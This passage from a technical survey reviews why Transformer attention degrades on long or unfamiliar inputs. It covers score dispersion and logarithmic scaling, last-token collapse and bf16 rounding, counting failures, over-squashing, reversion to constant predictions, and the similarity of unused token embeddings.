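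| Lookup | Adaptive temperature | 99.3% | 67.8% | 38.6% | 20.8% |
| Lookup | Both | 99.4% | 71.7% | 44.5% | 27.7% |

Normalisation helped consistently but never by more than about 7 points, so the altered scale explains only part of the loss. It works best when the irrelevant value vectors cancel out, because the remaining output then points along the relevant token's value vector and only its length is wrong. If the irrelevant vectors have a nonzero average, that average dominates the output, and rescaling does not change this. Li and colleagues found that each component varied less and less between inputs even with normalisation.

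Their one-layer models also had no skip connections. In a Pre-Norm Transformer, which has them, normalisation keeps the feed-forward layer's input at its usual size, but less of that input than usual comes from other tokens.

### Scaling the scores with length

The gap needed in the first example grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so an obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast the factor should grow.

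Chen and colleagues set the query, key and value matrices to the identity, gave every pair of tokens the same cosine similarity ρ and multiplied the scores by γ log n. When ρ = 0.5, a token's exponentiated score for itself is n^γ, and its exponentiated scores for all the others add up to about n^(1 + γ/2). These are equal at the critical value of γ, which is 2 here and 1/(1 − ρ) in general. The table shows the cosine similarity after one layer, starting from 0.5, as n goes to infinity. In the last column, the skip connection adds each token's old activation, which has length 1.

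| γ | Where each token attends | New cosine, no skip connection | New cosine, skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Evenly to all tokens | 1 | 0.80 |
| Exactly 2 | Half to itself, half to the others | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Above 2 | Only to itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Below the critical value of γ, the tokens merge in one layer unless a skip connection slows the merging. Above it, they stay apart, but only because attention no longer moves any information between them. A language model needs something between these extremes, with each token attending to a small group of similar tokens. Chen and colleagues showed that an intermediate range of γ can produce this if the similarities between tokens vary.

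The logarithmic rate depends on score gaps staying about the same as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), who treated the scores as normally distributed random numbers and derived a critical rate of √(log n). In that model, the highest of n scores moves further above the average as n grows, so the gap widens on its own and the factor can grow more slowly.

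*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives a rule that covers both cases. For one attending token, let N(t) be the number of tokens that score within t of the highest score, including the highest-scoring token itself. The critical factor is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all t. A much smaller factor leaves the top tokens with similar weights, and a much larger one puts almost all the weight on a single token. If 100,000 tokens all score 5 below the best one, the critical factor is about 2.3. If three tokens score 0.1 below the best one, it is about 14. A few near-copies of the relevant token can therefore be harder to separate from it than 100,000 unrelated tokens.

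Several schemes for long inputs already scale attention scores. Qwen's 2023 models multiply them by log n/log n_train when the text length n exceeds the training length n_train. SSMax (2025) multiplies them by s·log n, where each head learns its own s, and SWAN-GPT (2025) also uses a logarithmic factor. YaRN (2023), a method for extending trained models to longer inputs, scales both queries and keys, so its scores grow as (log n)². In Chen and colleagues' model, this growth is faster than the critical rate, so every token would eventually attend only to itself, although they present their theorem as a justification for YaRN too.

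The best growth rate for the factor varies between models. Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on 8,192-token inputs, on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. At that maximum length, perplexity was lowest when the factor grew as (log n)², reaching 1.33, compared with 1.15 under Qwen's own rule. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT on 1,024-token texts with a learnable factor for each position, the factor grew only about as fast as √(log n). The rates they calculated from the attention scores alone were also above log n for Qwen and below it for the small GPT.

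Another test suggests that a growing scaling factor helps more than sharpening attention by a fixed amount. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) introduced HypeNet, which combines softmax attention with a kind that needs less compute, and tested how well it could find a specific piece of information in a long text. Without score scaling, HypeNet did poorly on longer texts. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.5 helped, but a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped more.

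### From dispersion to wrong answers

Some heads should spread their attention widely. For example, a head that helps to identify the language of a text can be more reliable when it averages over more tokens, because averaging reduces the noise from differences between texts in the same language. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) measured the entropy of attention in each head and distinguished "rigid" heads, which spread attention densely whatever the query, from "dynamic" heads, whose spread depends on the query. Multiplying every head's scores by the same factor could damage the useful averaging of rigid heads, which is one reason to let each head learn its own factor, as SSMax does.

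The best evidence that dispersion causes errors comes from document search. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Qwen3-0.6B to read a whole collection of 256 documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. On queries from the MS MARCO search dataset, the model chose the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, 18.8% from 5,000 and 0.2% from 10,000 (about a million tokens).

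As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in one of the later layers fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's overall size barely changed. By then, the output consisted almost entirely of material from irrelevant documents. Some heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model produced the right code.

Gollapudi and colleagues then scaled the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and limited how many documents took part in attention in the middle layers. These changes raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is strong evidence that dispersion causes part of the decline, because they intervened on attention instead of only observing it. But the accuracy of a conventional search model, which turns each document into a separate vector and has no softmax over the collection, also fell from 95.5%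 to 20.2%. Much of the drop must therefore come from the larger number of similar documents to choose from.

Long inputs do not always cause harmful dispersion. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler text and asked small language models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. This is compatible with the lemma of Veličković and colleagues, because a single relevant token that scores 15 above the filler still gets 99% of the attention weight at that length. All of Liu's tests stayed within the models' context windows, so training may have taught the models to produce gaps that large.

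When the filler instead consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% for inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu attributes this to competition for attention. However, all of these long inputs included at least one sentence giving a different code for the same word. If nothing indicates which code is correct, a model can only guess. In shorter inputs without such contradictions, the models were right at least 97% of the time despite the similar sentences.

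Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received. Across about 126,000 trials with five models, this amount explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the input length explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed close to zero until the correct sentence's attention weight fell to about 0.35, so moderate dispersion did little harm. However, Liu did not intervene on attention, and a contradictory sentence both draws attention away from the correct one and makes the question ambiguous. The correlation therefore cannot show that reduced attention caused the errors.

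Unfamiliar positions can cause errors without any dispersion. Liu masked the neutral filler so that no token could attend to it, but left the other tokens' position numbers unchanged. The softmax then divided its weight among only a few tokens, yet the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50%. The likely cause is the large gap in position numbers, which would not have occurred in training. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B was much less sensitive to this gap.

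In the document-search experiment, by contrast, Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position numbers for each document and always placed the query at position 300. Positions therefore stayed familiar however large the collection became, but the model still failed. This shows that dispersion and unfamiliar positions are separate problems, though an ordinary text longer than any in training can cause both.

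## When two long inputs become indistinguishable

As attention spreads over more tokens, each token has less effect on the output. One extra token at the end of a long text may have so little effect that the model's output is the same with or without it. Barbero and colleagues proved in 2024 that this must happen for certain pairs of inputs once they are long enough.

### Repeating the last token

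The theorem compares a text of n tokens with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more at the end, such as strings of 500 and 501 ones. As n grows, the final vectors of the last token in each text become arbitrarily close. This holds if the number of layers is fixed, activations stay within some maximum size, and the effect of position on attention scores fades to zero as the distance between two tokens grows.

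The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. The two last tokens are copies of the same token, so they start with the same vector. Because of the causal mask, the tokens that the two texts share have the same vectors in both. The last tokens' attention weights can differ only because the longer text contains one more token and its last token is one step further from the shared tokens.

Both effects vanish as n grows. The extra token's weight is at most a constant times 1/n. The one-step shift barely changes the scores of distant tokens, because their positional information has faded. It can change the scores of nearby tokens, but their number is fixed, so their combined weight also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights therefore goes to zero, and so does the difference between the two attention outputs.

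The skip connection then adds the same vector to both outputs, and the feed-forward layer turns close inputs into close outputs. The next layer therefore receives two nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

The proof needs the repeated token because of the skip connection. If one text ended in 0 and the other in 1, the skip connection would carry two different vectors forward, and nothing would force them to converge.

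Barbero and colleagues also give an example in which the weights stay different. If the scores run 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, the absolute differences between the weights add up to 0.92 at every even length, out of a maximum of 2. But different weights can still produce the same output. If each token's value equals its score, both weighted averages are 0.73. The example therefore shows that this step of the proof can fail, but not that the two texts stay distinguishable.

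The assumption about position is a gap because most current models use rotary encoding, which may not satisfy it. Barbero and colleagues relied on an earlier claim that the effect of rotary encoding decays with distance, but they acknowledge later work showing that this holds only under specific conditions. When they tested a single layer with random weights, representations converged at similar lengths under four treatments of position, including no positional encoding. This makes the conclusion plausible for rotary encoding but doesn't prove it.

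### When rounding removes the difference

With exact arithmetic, the two final vectors can stay slightly different at every length. But computers round numbers, and many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits.

Suppose a head attends equally to n tokens, of which n − 1 have the value 1 and one has the value 0. Its output is 1 − 1/n. The largest bf16 number below 1 is 1 − 1/256, so at n = 256 the output is still distinct from 1. At n = 1,024 the output rounds to 1, the same output the head would produce without the zero.

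The theorem's pairs can become indistinguishable at much shorter lengths, because the two inputs differ by only one extra copy of a token that is already common. For example, a zero followed by 18 ones averages 1 − 1/19, and a zero followed by 19 ones averages 1 − 1/20. Both round to 243/256 in bf16.

The length at which this happens depends on how the model encodes the information. If the zero has the value 1 and the ones have the value 0, the head outputs 1/n. Because bf16 numbers are much closer together near zero, 1/n and 1/(n + 1) stay distinct for every n up to 180. The theorem guarantees that consecutive counts will become indistinguishable at some length, but it does not give that length.

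Once the final vectors are identical, the model must give both strings the same answer, so at least one of its counts is wrong. Barbero and colleagues point out that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in even fewer digits to make it faster, should make the vectors identical at shorter input lengths.

### The tests of 2024

Barbero and colleagues looked for the effect in Gemma 7B. They asked the model to count the 1s in a string, added another 1, and measured the largest difference in any component of the last-layer vectors. For strings made only of 1s, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of around 50. For random digits ending in a single or a double 1, the difference also trended downwards, but more slowly.

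When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, began to answer "one" instead of "zero" at about 300 elements. It did considerably better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. Warning it that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped a lot, and so did replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros.

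These results fit the theorem less closely than the Gemma measurements do. In the main copying prompt, the question came after the string, so the two inputs differed in one digit some way before the end. A similar argument covers this case, since each token of the question can give the lone zero only a small weight if attention disperses. But the hint worked, which suggests that information about the zero was still available at those lengths. If that information had vanished from every vector the model could read, the hint could at most have changed the model's guess. The result for alternating digits may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model guesses the most common digit. That guess is always wrong on a run of ones with a single zero, but it has a reasonable chance of being right on a string that is half zeros.

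In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a string, or count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it was roughly estimating the count and outputting a common number. This fits the unusually small errors for strings of about 100 ones.

If neighbouring lengths merge, that would explain why a model fails to distinguish 200 ones from 201, but not why it outputs 100 for both 80 and 150. A related proof in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as a run of one token gets longer, the final vector of its last token converges to the vector the token would have if it stood alone. All sufficiently long runs therefore end up near the same point, whether they contain 500 copies or 900.

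Softmax causes a separate problem because it produces an average, which preserves proportions but not totals. Without a causal mask or positional information, a Transformer gives the strings 10 and 1100 the same representations, since both are half ones. This happens even with very short strings and does not depend on rounding. The mask and positional information make counting possible, but the model has to learn to use them to recover the total.

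### Counting and copying in newer models

Newer models still lose count of repeated items, but the newer tests use different prompts, so their results can't be compared directly with those for Gemini 1.5. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items without error, while the 2-billion-parameter version was right 78% of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used rows of one repeated letter, separated by commas. The largest counting capacity it measured was below about 820 items. This limit came from wrong answers rather than a lack of output space, since the models had room to write thousands of tokens.

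Counting failures may have a cause other than last-token collapse. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced counting failures to a specific computation inside the model, which *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) summarises as a late feed-forward layer overwriting a correct count. If so, the model's representations still distinguished the strings before that layer, and more precise arithmetic would not fix the error.

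*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study of 18 models including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, asked models to reproduce a series of repeated words and found that performance fell as the series got longer. This task mixes errors in reading with errors in generation, because a model that reproduces a long series also has to write a long one. The tests were run for Chroma, and The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* notes that the company sells a database that becomes more valuable when models handle long inputs badly.

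### Remedies that help copying more than counting

The simplest remedy is to break up the repetition. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma to copy a string of ones with a comma after every third digit, the vectors stayed well separated. Tokenisers sometimes have a similar effect by accident, because they can turn 11111 into fewer than five tokens.

Barbero and colleagues also recommend limiting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. A zero at the end of a long run of ones then keeps a substantial share of the attention weight, however long the run is. But a model with only windowed layers would be worse at counting. If its windows, combined across all layers, reach back fewer than 5,000 tokens, the last token of 5,000 ones receives exactly the same information as the last token of 5,001 ones. With relative positions, their final vectors are then equal even with unlimited precision.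 Some layers must attend to the whole string for the model to distinguish these lengths.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If one token scores φ and all the others score b, that token receives all the weight once φ − b reaches 1/(α − 1), which is 2 for α = 1.5, regardless of length. With the softmax, a lead of 2 gives the token only 0.7% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. The paper shows that α-entmax can keep representations distinct at lengths where the softmax makes them converge. But if the 1s in a string all have the same score, α-entmax weights them equally, just as the softmax does, so it can find a digit that differs from the rest but doesn't directly help with counting identical digits.

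### Over-squashing

Last-token collapse involves comparing two whole inputs, while over-squashing concerns how much a change in one token can affect the final vector, depending on the token's position. The term "over-squashing" comes from graph neural networks, where each node must fit information from a rapidly growing neighbourhood into a fixed-size vector.

Under a causal mask, each layer can keep information at its position or move it to a later one. The last token's information therefore has only one route to the final vector at that position: staying there through every layer. Earlier tokens have many routes, because their information can move at different layers and stop at different positions along the way. In a three-layer model with a five-token input, the first token has 15 routes to the final prediction, the third has 6 and the last has 1.

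If each token attends equally to every token visible to it, early tokens contribute far more than later ones to the last token's vector. With four tokens and no skip connections, the first token contributes 52% of that vector after two layers, and the last token itself contributes 6%. After three layers, the shares are 72% and 1.6%.

Barbero and colleagues proved an upper bound on this sensitivity that, like their later bound for attention sinks, is a sum over routes. A step in which information stays at the same token contributes its attention weight, adjusted for normalisation, plus 1 for the skip connection. The added 1 helps keep the contribution of the last token's only route from shrinking towards zero. In a special case where attention and the skip connection contribute equally at every layer, the bound still falls to zero for every token except the first as depth goes to infinity.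 They call this case degenerate and note that real models have many ways to avoid it.

The limit is an upper bound, so a token with many routes could still have little influence. Barbero and colleagues use the number of routes to explain why Gemini found a zero more easily at the start of a string than at the end. They also connect it to the "U-shape effect", in which models retrieve information best from the start and the end of a long input. They have to add a learned preference for recent tokens to explain the good retrieval from the end. That preference predicts that Gemini would find the final zero easily, so they can explain both results only by changing which effect dominates.

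*A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) groups over-squashing and last-token collapse together as effects of input length, but the two can occur separately. Two inputs that differ in their first word may have clearly different final vectors even if over-squashing has left the last few words with almost no influence. Strong influence from early tokens can also be a problem, because a small change near the start then spreads through the whole text. The survey lists gates that weaken the attention output and sharply focused heads as ways to limit this spread.

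### Why length alone does not cause rank collapse

Barbero and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank collapse implies last-token collapse, because two vectors close to a common average are also close to each other. The converse fails because rank collapse requires every pair of tokens to be close, including the first two. For example, given a zero followed by 999 ones, a single layer with equal attention and no skip connection outputs 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and so on. The last two outputs differ by only a millionth, but the first two differ by 0.5, so the matrix must be at least 0.25 from one with identical rows. Under the causal mask, adding more ones doesn't affect the first two outputs, so only further layers could bring them together.

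Nearly all the outputs in this example are close to 1, so the average similarity over all pairs would be high. Mean similarity on long repetitive inputs can therefore be high even when early tokens have not merged at all.

Barbero and colleagues also write that rank collapse "only really occurs in linear systems". That seems too strong, given how similar ALBERT's tokens became past the trained depth.

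### How much this matters for ordinary text

A string of identical tokens is an extreme case, because the tokens' content can't make attention favor one copy over another. In ordinary text, an attention head can give a relevant word a much higher score than its surroundings. In Liu's test, a small Qwen model retrieved a four-digit code from 32,000 tokens of neutral filler almost every time, so changing the code must still have changed the final vector enough to change the answer.

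The theory extends beyond repeated tokens. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in models with a causal mask, small changes to a long input have small effects on the output, and describes Barbero and colleagues' theorem as a special case of this result. The causal mask made the proof harder because changing the first token also strongly affects the next few. A model with this continuity property would struggle to tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones, since changing any digit changes the answer. Most questions about ordinary documents don't depend on every token in this way.

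*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs always lead to different vectors. This is compatible with the collapse theorem, because the distance between two vectors can approach zero without reaching it. One test compared prompts with the same correct answer but different separators, such as an arrow and a colon. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between vectors on a translation task grew from 0.69 in the first layer to 4.20 in the last. But these were the vectors of the separators themselves, so each pair began with two different tokens. The test does not cover the repeated last token, for which the theorem predicts convergence.

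Even in ordinary text, the last token's vector loses detail as the input grows. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct Wikipedia passages using only the last token's vector from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder's score for recovering the right words fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, while the general topic survived much better. With a smaller Llama model, the score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and was no lower at 256. Some of the loss may come from the decoder. The loss also does the model little harm, because later layers can still get the missing details by attending to earlier tokens.

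Small distances between vectors are also common in short inputs. *TIDE* (2026) compared short sentences that differed in one token and found that their vectors stayed close through most layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, especially when the differing tokens were numbers. Length cannot explain this result, so a small distance between the vectors of two long inputs is not enough to show that length erased their differences.

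*How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (Sun and Hsieh, 2024) tests inputs beyond the training length by shuffling the distant part of a text and measuring how much the vectors of later tokens change direction. The score is the cosine similarity between a token's vectors before and after shuffling, minus the average similarity between different tokens' vectors. A rotary-encoding model trained on 1,024-token texts scored unusually low on longer inputs, as did Llama 3 8B beyond its training length. Sun and Hsieh conclude that these models absorb too much noise from distant text, which is the opposite of losing sensitivity to it.

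However, their score cannot distinguish between those two possibilities. If every vector pointed in the same direction, both similarities would be 1 and the score would be 0, just as it would be if shuffling had changed the vectors completely. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was extremely high for synthetic sequences of 16,000 tokens, so convergence may explain part of the low score there. In all the models they tested, vectors also became more alike as shuffling made the preceding text more disordered and harder to compress. Barbero and colleagues' examples use strings of ones, which are about as easy to compress as text can be, so the repetition in those examples cannot explain this effect.

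## Unfamiliar content at ordinary depth and length

A short input can also be unlike anything in the training data, because it contains unusual numbers, new symbols or scrambled words. The model still applies its usual number of layers, and each softmax still covers a familiar number of tokens, so any convergence must come from the content. In experiments, some kinds of unfamiliar content make a network's outputs converge, while others push them further apart.

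### Drifting towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that a network's predictions move towards the best constant guess as inputs become less like the training data. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class. If 70% of the training photos show cats and 30% show dogs, the predicted probabilities for increasingly unfamiliar photos should approach 70% and 30%. A network trained with squared error should approach the average label. Networks that predict a variance as well as a mean should approach a high variance. The networks in the paper did so, which shows that the drift is not just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

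Kang and colleagues tested this with eight training datasets, seven of images and one of text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the best constant.

Only the text experiment used a Transformer, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, which classified Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar reviews came from different users, and Kang and colleagues kept only those the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. This selection makes the result weak evidence about Transformers, because classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so keeping only misclassified reviews would probably bring the predictions closer to the constant even on familiar reviews.

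The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, unfamiliar inputs produce a weaker signal in the later layers, because their activations lie mostly outside the few directions that the trained weights respond to. Suppose a layer turns the vector (h₁, h₂) into h₁ + 2. The familiar vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0) give 7 and −3. The unfamiliar vectors (0.3, 5) and (−0.3, 5) are about as long, but they give 2.3 and 1.7, which are both close to the constant term, 2.

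Second, the constant terms of a trained network add up to roughly the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the signal at a late layer to zero and comparing the output with that guess. They also proved a limited version of the mechanism for deep networks without attention, where the constant term matches the best constant guess only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

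The mechanism was measured only in image networks, none of them Transformers. It also appeared in small networks with layer normalisation. Normalisation fixes the length of an activation, but a vector of the usual length can still lie outside the directions that the next layer responds to. Something similar could therefore happen in a Transformer.

There are clear exceptions. Kang and colleagues made adversarial images of handwritten digits, with small changes calculated to cause classification errors. These images produced larger activations than ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photos of faces, blurring the photos moved predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the estimated ages, moving them away from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the uneven texture as if it were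 wrinkles.

A constant prediction can be useful. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible response to a ten-class image problem, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives declining the highest reward. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did.

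A language model's best constant guess is to predict token frequencies, and a network with rank collapse ends up doing the same. But reversion to a constant means that different inputs lead to the same output, which can happen without the tokens within any one input merging.

### Regression predictions that level off

Small Transformers trained on regression offer a more direct test. In in-context learning, a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer models to predict g(x) for a new x, given example pairs (x, g(x)). The function g was a polynomial, and they trained a separate model for each degree from 1 to 6. In training, the inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1.

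When the new x moved far outside this range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits, regardless of the examples in the prompt. The limits differed for large positive and large negative x. In a version of the degree-4 model, they were −1.13 and 2.04. Neither was close to the best constant guess, which was 0 because the training coefficients were symmetric around zero. In a second task with ten input variables, the limits also depended on which variable became large.

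The final normalisation is part of the explanation. It limits the norm of the last activation and therefore the size of the prediction, while a polynomial can grow without bound. But this limit doesn't force predictions to settle at one value.

Naim and colleagues explain the settling with a calculation for a single attention layer that receives numbers as multiples of one vector. They leave out normalisation, positions and feed-forward layers. The score between the new input x and an earlier number xⱼ is then αxxⱼ, where α depends on the head's weights, and the score of x with itself is αx². If α is positive, αx² eventually exceeds all the other scores and x attends only to itself. If α is negative, x attends to the smallest or largest number in the context. In total, the attention output approaches

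x·a + b,

where the vector a depends on the weights and the number of context tokens but not on their values. The examples affect only b, which stops growing as x grows.

Normalisation then removes most of the examples' influence. Suppose a is (1, 0), and two prompts with different examples give b = (0, 1) and b = (0, −1). The two outputs point 90 degrees apart at x = 1, but only 1.1 degrees apart at x = 100. If the same thing happens in the full model, it is a kind of last-token collapse that requires neither a long input nor repeated tokens. Naim and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they tracked the predictions rather than the distance between final activations.

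### When one large number takes the attention

In the calculation above, attention narrows as the input grows. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) found the same narrowing in a simpler task. They trained small Transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers mostly between −2 and 2. The models still worked on much longer sequences of such numbers. But when a sequence contained the value 70, one attention layer gave that number almost all its weight, and the model answered that every number was positive even when some were not. The same models could classify each number in such a sequence correctly when asked about it individually, so the input still contained the signs of the other numbers.

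Here attention concentrates on one token instead of dispersing. The output is then close to that token's value vector, so inputs that share the token look alike, whereas dispersed attention makes inputs with similar averages look alike. Unlike an attention sink, a large number can also contribute a large value vector.

The score gap needed to put nearly all the weight on one token grows with the length of the input. In *SSA*, Naim and colleagues treat a gap of about 4 as enough, but a lead of 4 over every other token guarantees a weight of 0.93 among 5 tokens and only 0.58 among 41.

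The effect may matter less for language models that receive numbers as text. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same task, handled large numbers but failed on sequences longer than those in training. In the small models, the vector for 70 is 70 times as long as the vector for 1 before any normalisation. A language model receives "70" as one or two tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a larger number needn't have a longer vector.

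### Does concentration cause the regression errors?

*SSA* presents the concentration of attention on a few tokens as a root cause of failure on unfamiliar inputs. Polynomial experiments by Naim and colleagues suggest it plays a more limited role. The researchers calculated the effective number of tokens a head uses with the formula 1/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ are the attention weights. This gives 20 when attention is spread equally over 20 tokens and 1 when it all goes to a single token. When the new x came from a range nine times wider than in training, the average effective number in the first layer fell to about 1.8.

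They then tried to repair the models. In the table below, the inputs stayed between −1 and 1, but the coefficients of the line to be predicted ranged from −σ to σ. The entries are mean squared errors. Ordinary least-squares regression would have zero error in every column.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
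| Trained with linear attention (no softmax) | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
| No attention or normalisation | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Standard, trained on a range of −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Transformer with built-in regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Removing the softmax did not prevent the errors, and a network without attention, which averaged its encodings of the examples, also made them. Flattening a trained model's attention by dividing its scores by 5 raised the error at σ = 10 to 32. So neither concentrated attention nor final normalisation can be the only cause of these errors.

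Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was while moving the new x, but tested these repairs while enlarging the coefficients. Flatter attention might help more when the new x is outside the training range.

The raw errors also exaggerate the failure, because larger coefficients produce larger targets. The standard model's error divided by the average squared target was 0.15 at σ = 3 and 0.65 at σ = 10. A model that always answered 0 would get an error of 1 on this measure, so even at σ = 10 the predictions depended on the examples to some extent.

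A model that Naim and colleagues trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also failed on inputs from −1 to 0, even though these were no larger in magnitude. Training on a wider range helped a great deal but somewhat reduced accuracy near zero. The most accurate model on large coefficients used a Transformer only to compute features and then fitted the examples with a standard regression formula, so its predictions scale with the examples by design.

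### Unseen tokens that are already alike

The vectors entering a Transformer's first layer can already be nearly identical. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but never appear in its training data. Many models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so each token's starting vector is also used to compute its score as a possible next token. Training therefore changes this vector even if the token never appears.

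Two forces act on it. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks all the vectors slightly at every step. The training loss also lowers the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, by pushing their vectors away from the model's final activations. Two unseen tokens receive almost the same push. Lazić and colleagues proved for plain gradient descent that each step multiplies the distance between their vectors by at most

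1 − λη + ηr²p,

where λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the maximum length of a final activation, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token. As the model learns not to predict them, p approaches zero. With λη = 0.001 and negligible p, the distance falls to at most 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000.

A smaller distance does not by itself mean a higher cosine similarity. Weight decay shortens both vectors without turning them, so it must be the shared push that brings their directions together. This would explain why Lazić and colleagues found high similarity between unseen tokens even without weight decay. The similarity was greater with normalisation in the last layer and with stronger weight decay. These experiments used AdamW, which is more complicated than the training method the proof covers.

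Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. Lazić and colleagues compared the mean cosine similarity among these tokens with that among 100 randomly chosen ordinary ones:

| Gemma 3 model | Unused, pretrained | Ordinary, pretrained | Unused, instruction-tuned | Ordinary, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
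| 12B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are clearly more alike than ordinary ones in every model, but they are close to sharing a direction only in the smallest model. A cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees, and 0.29 to about 73 degrees, so "collapse" is a strong word for most of these values.

This similarity is stored in the weights, and a prompt of two unseen tokens is enough to expose it. Because it doesn't arise from averaging over many tokens or applying too many layers, shortening the input or running fewer layers would not remove it.

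Lazić and colleagues studied the consequences in 10-layer models that solved logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", writing out their reasoning before the answer. A standard model failed when even one symbol was an unseen token. It had learned never to output such tokens, so it ignored the symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. Similarity between unseen tokens cannot explain this failure, because the problem contained only one.

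Adding an attention component that copies input embeddings directly to the output fixed this problem when training used enough different symbols. The models still failed when every symbol was unseen, probably in part because the symbols' embeddings were too similar. When Lazić and colleagues froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, which are nearly perpendicular, the models could handle problems made entirely of unseen symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if training used enough symbols or the model had the copying component.

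High similarity does not always prevent generalisation. When the embeddings were reset only during the first 10,000 steps, the unseen tokens later returned to a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Models with the copying component still generalised well, except the one trained with the fewest symbols. The remaining differences were evidently large enough for attention to distinguish the symbols.

The 1B Gemma model needed about 5,000 fine-tuning steps to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems when the symbols were unused tokens, but fewer than 500 when they were adjectives or letters. The unused tokens' similar embeddings may have slowed learning, but the model also had to learn to output tokens it had previously learned to avoid.

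### Shuffled text

Shuffling a text's tokens keeps its length and the number of times each token appears, but destroys the grammar and much of the meaning. Researchers have measured the effect of shuffling with *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. Points along a wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire bends through so many directions that the points have a high effective rank.

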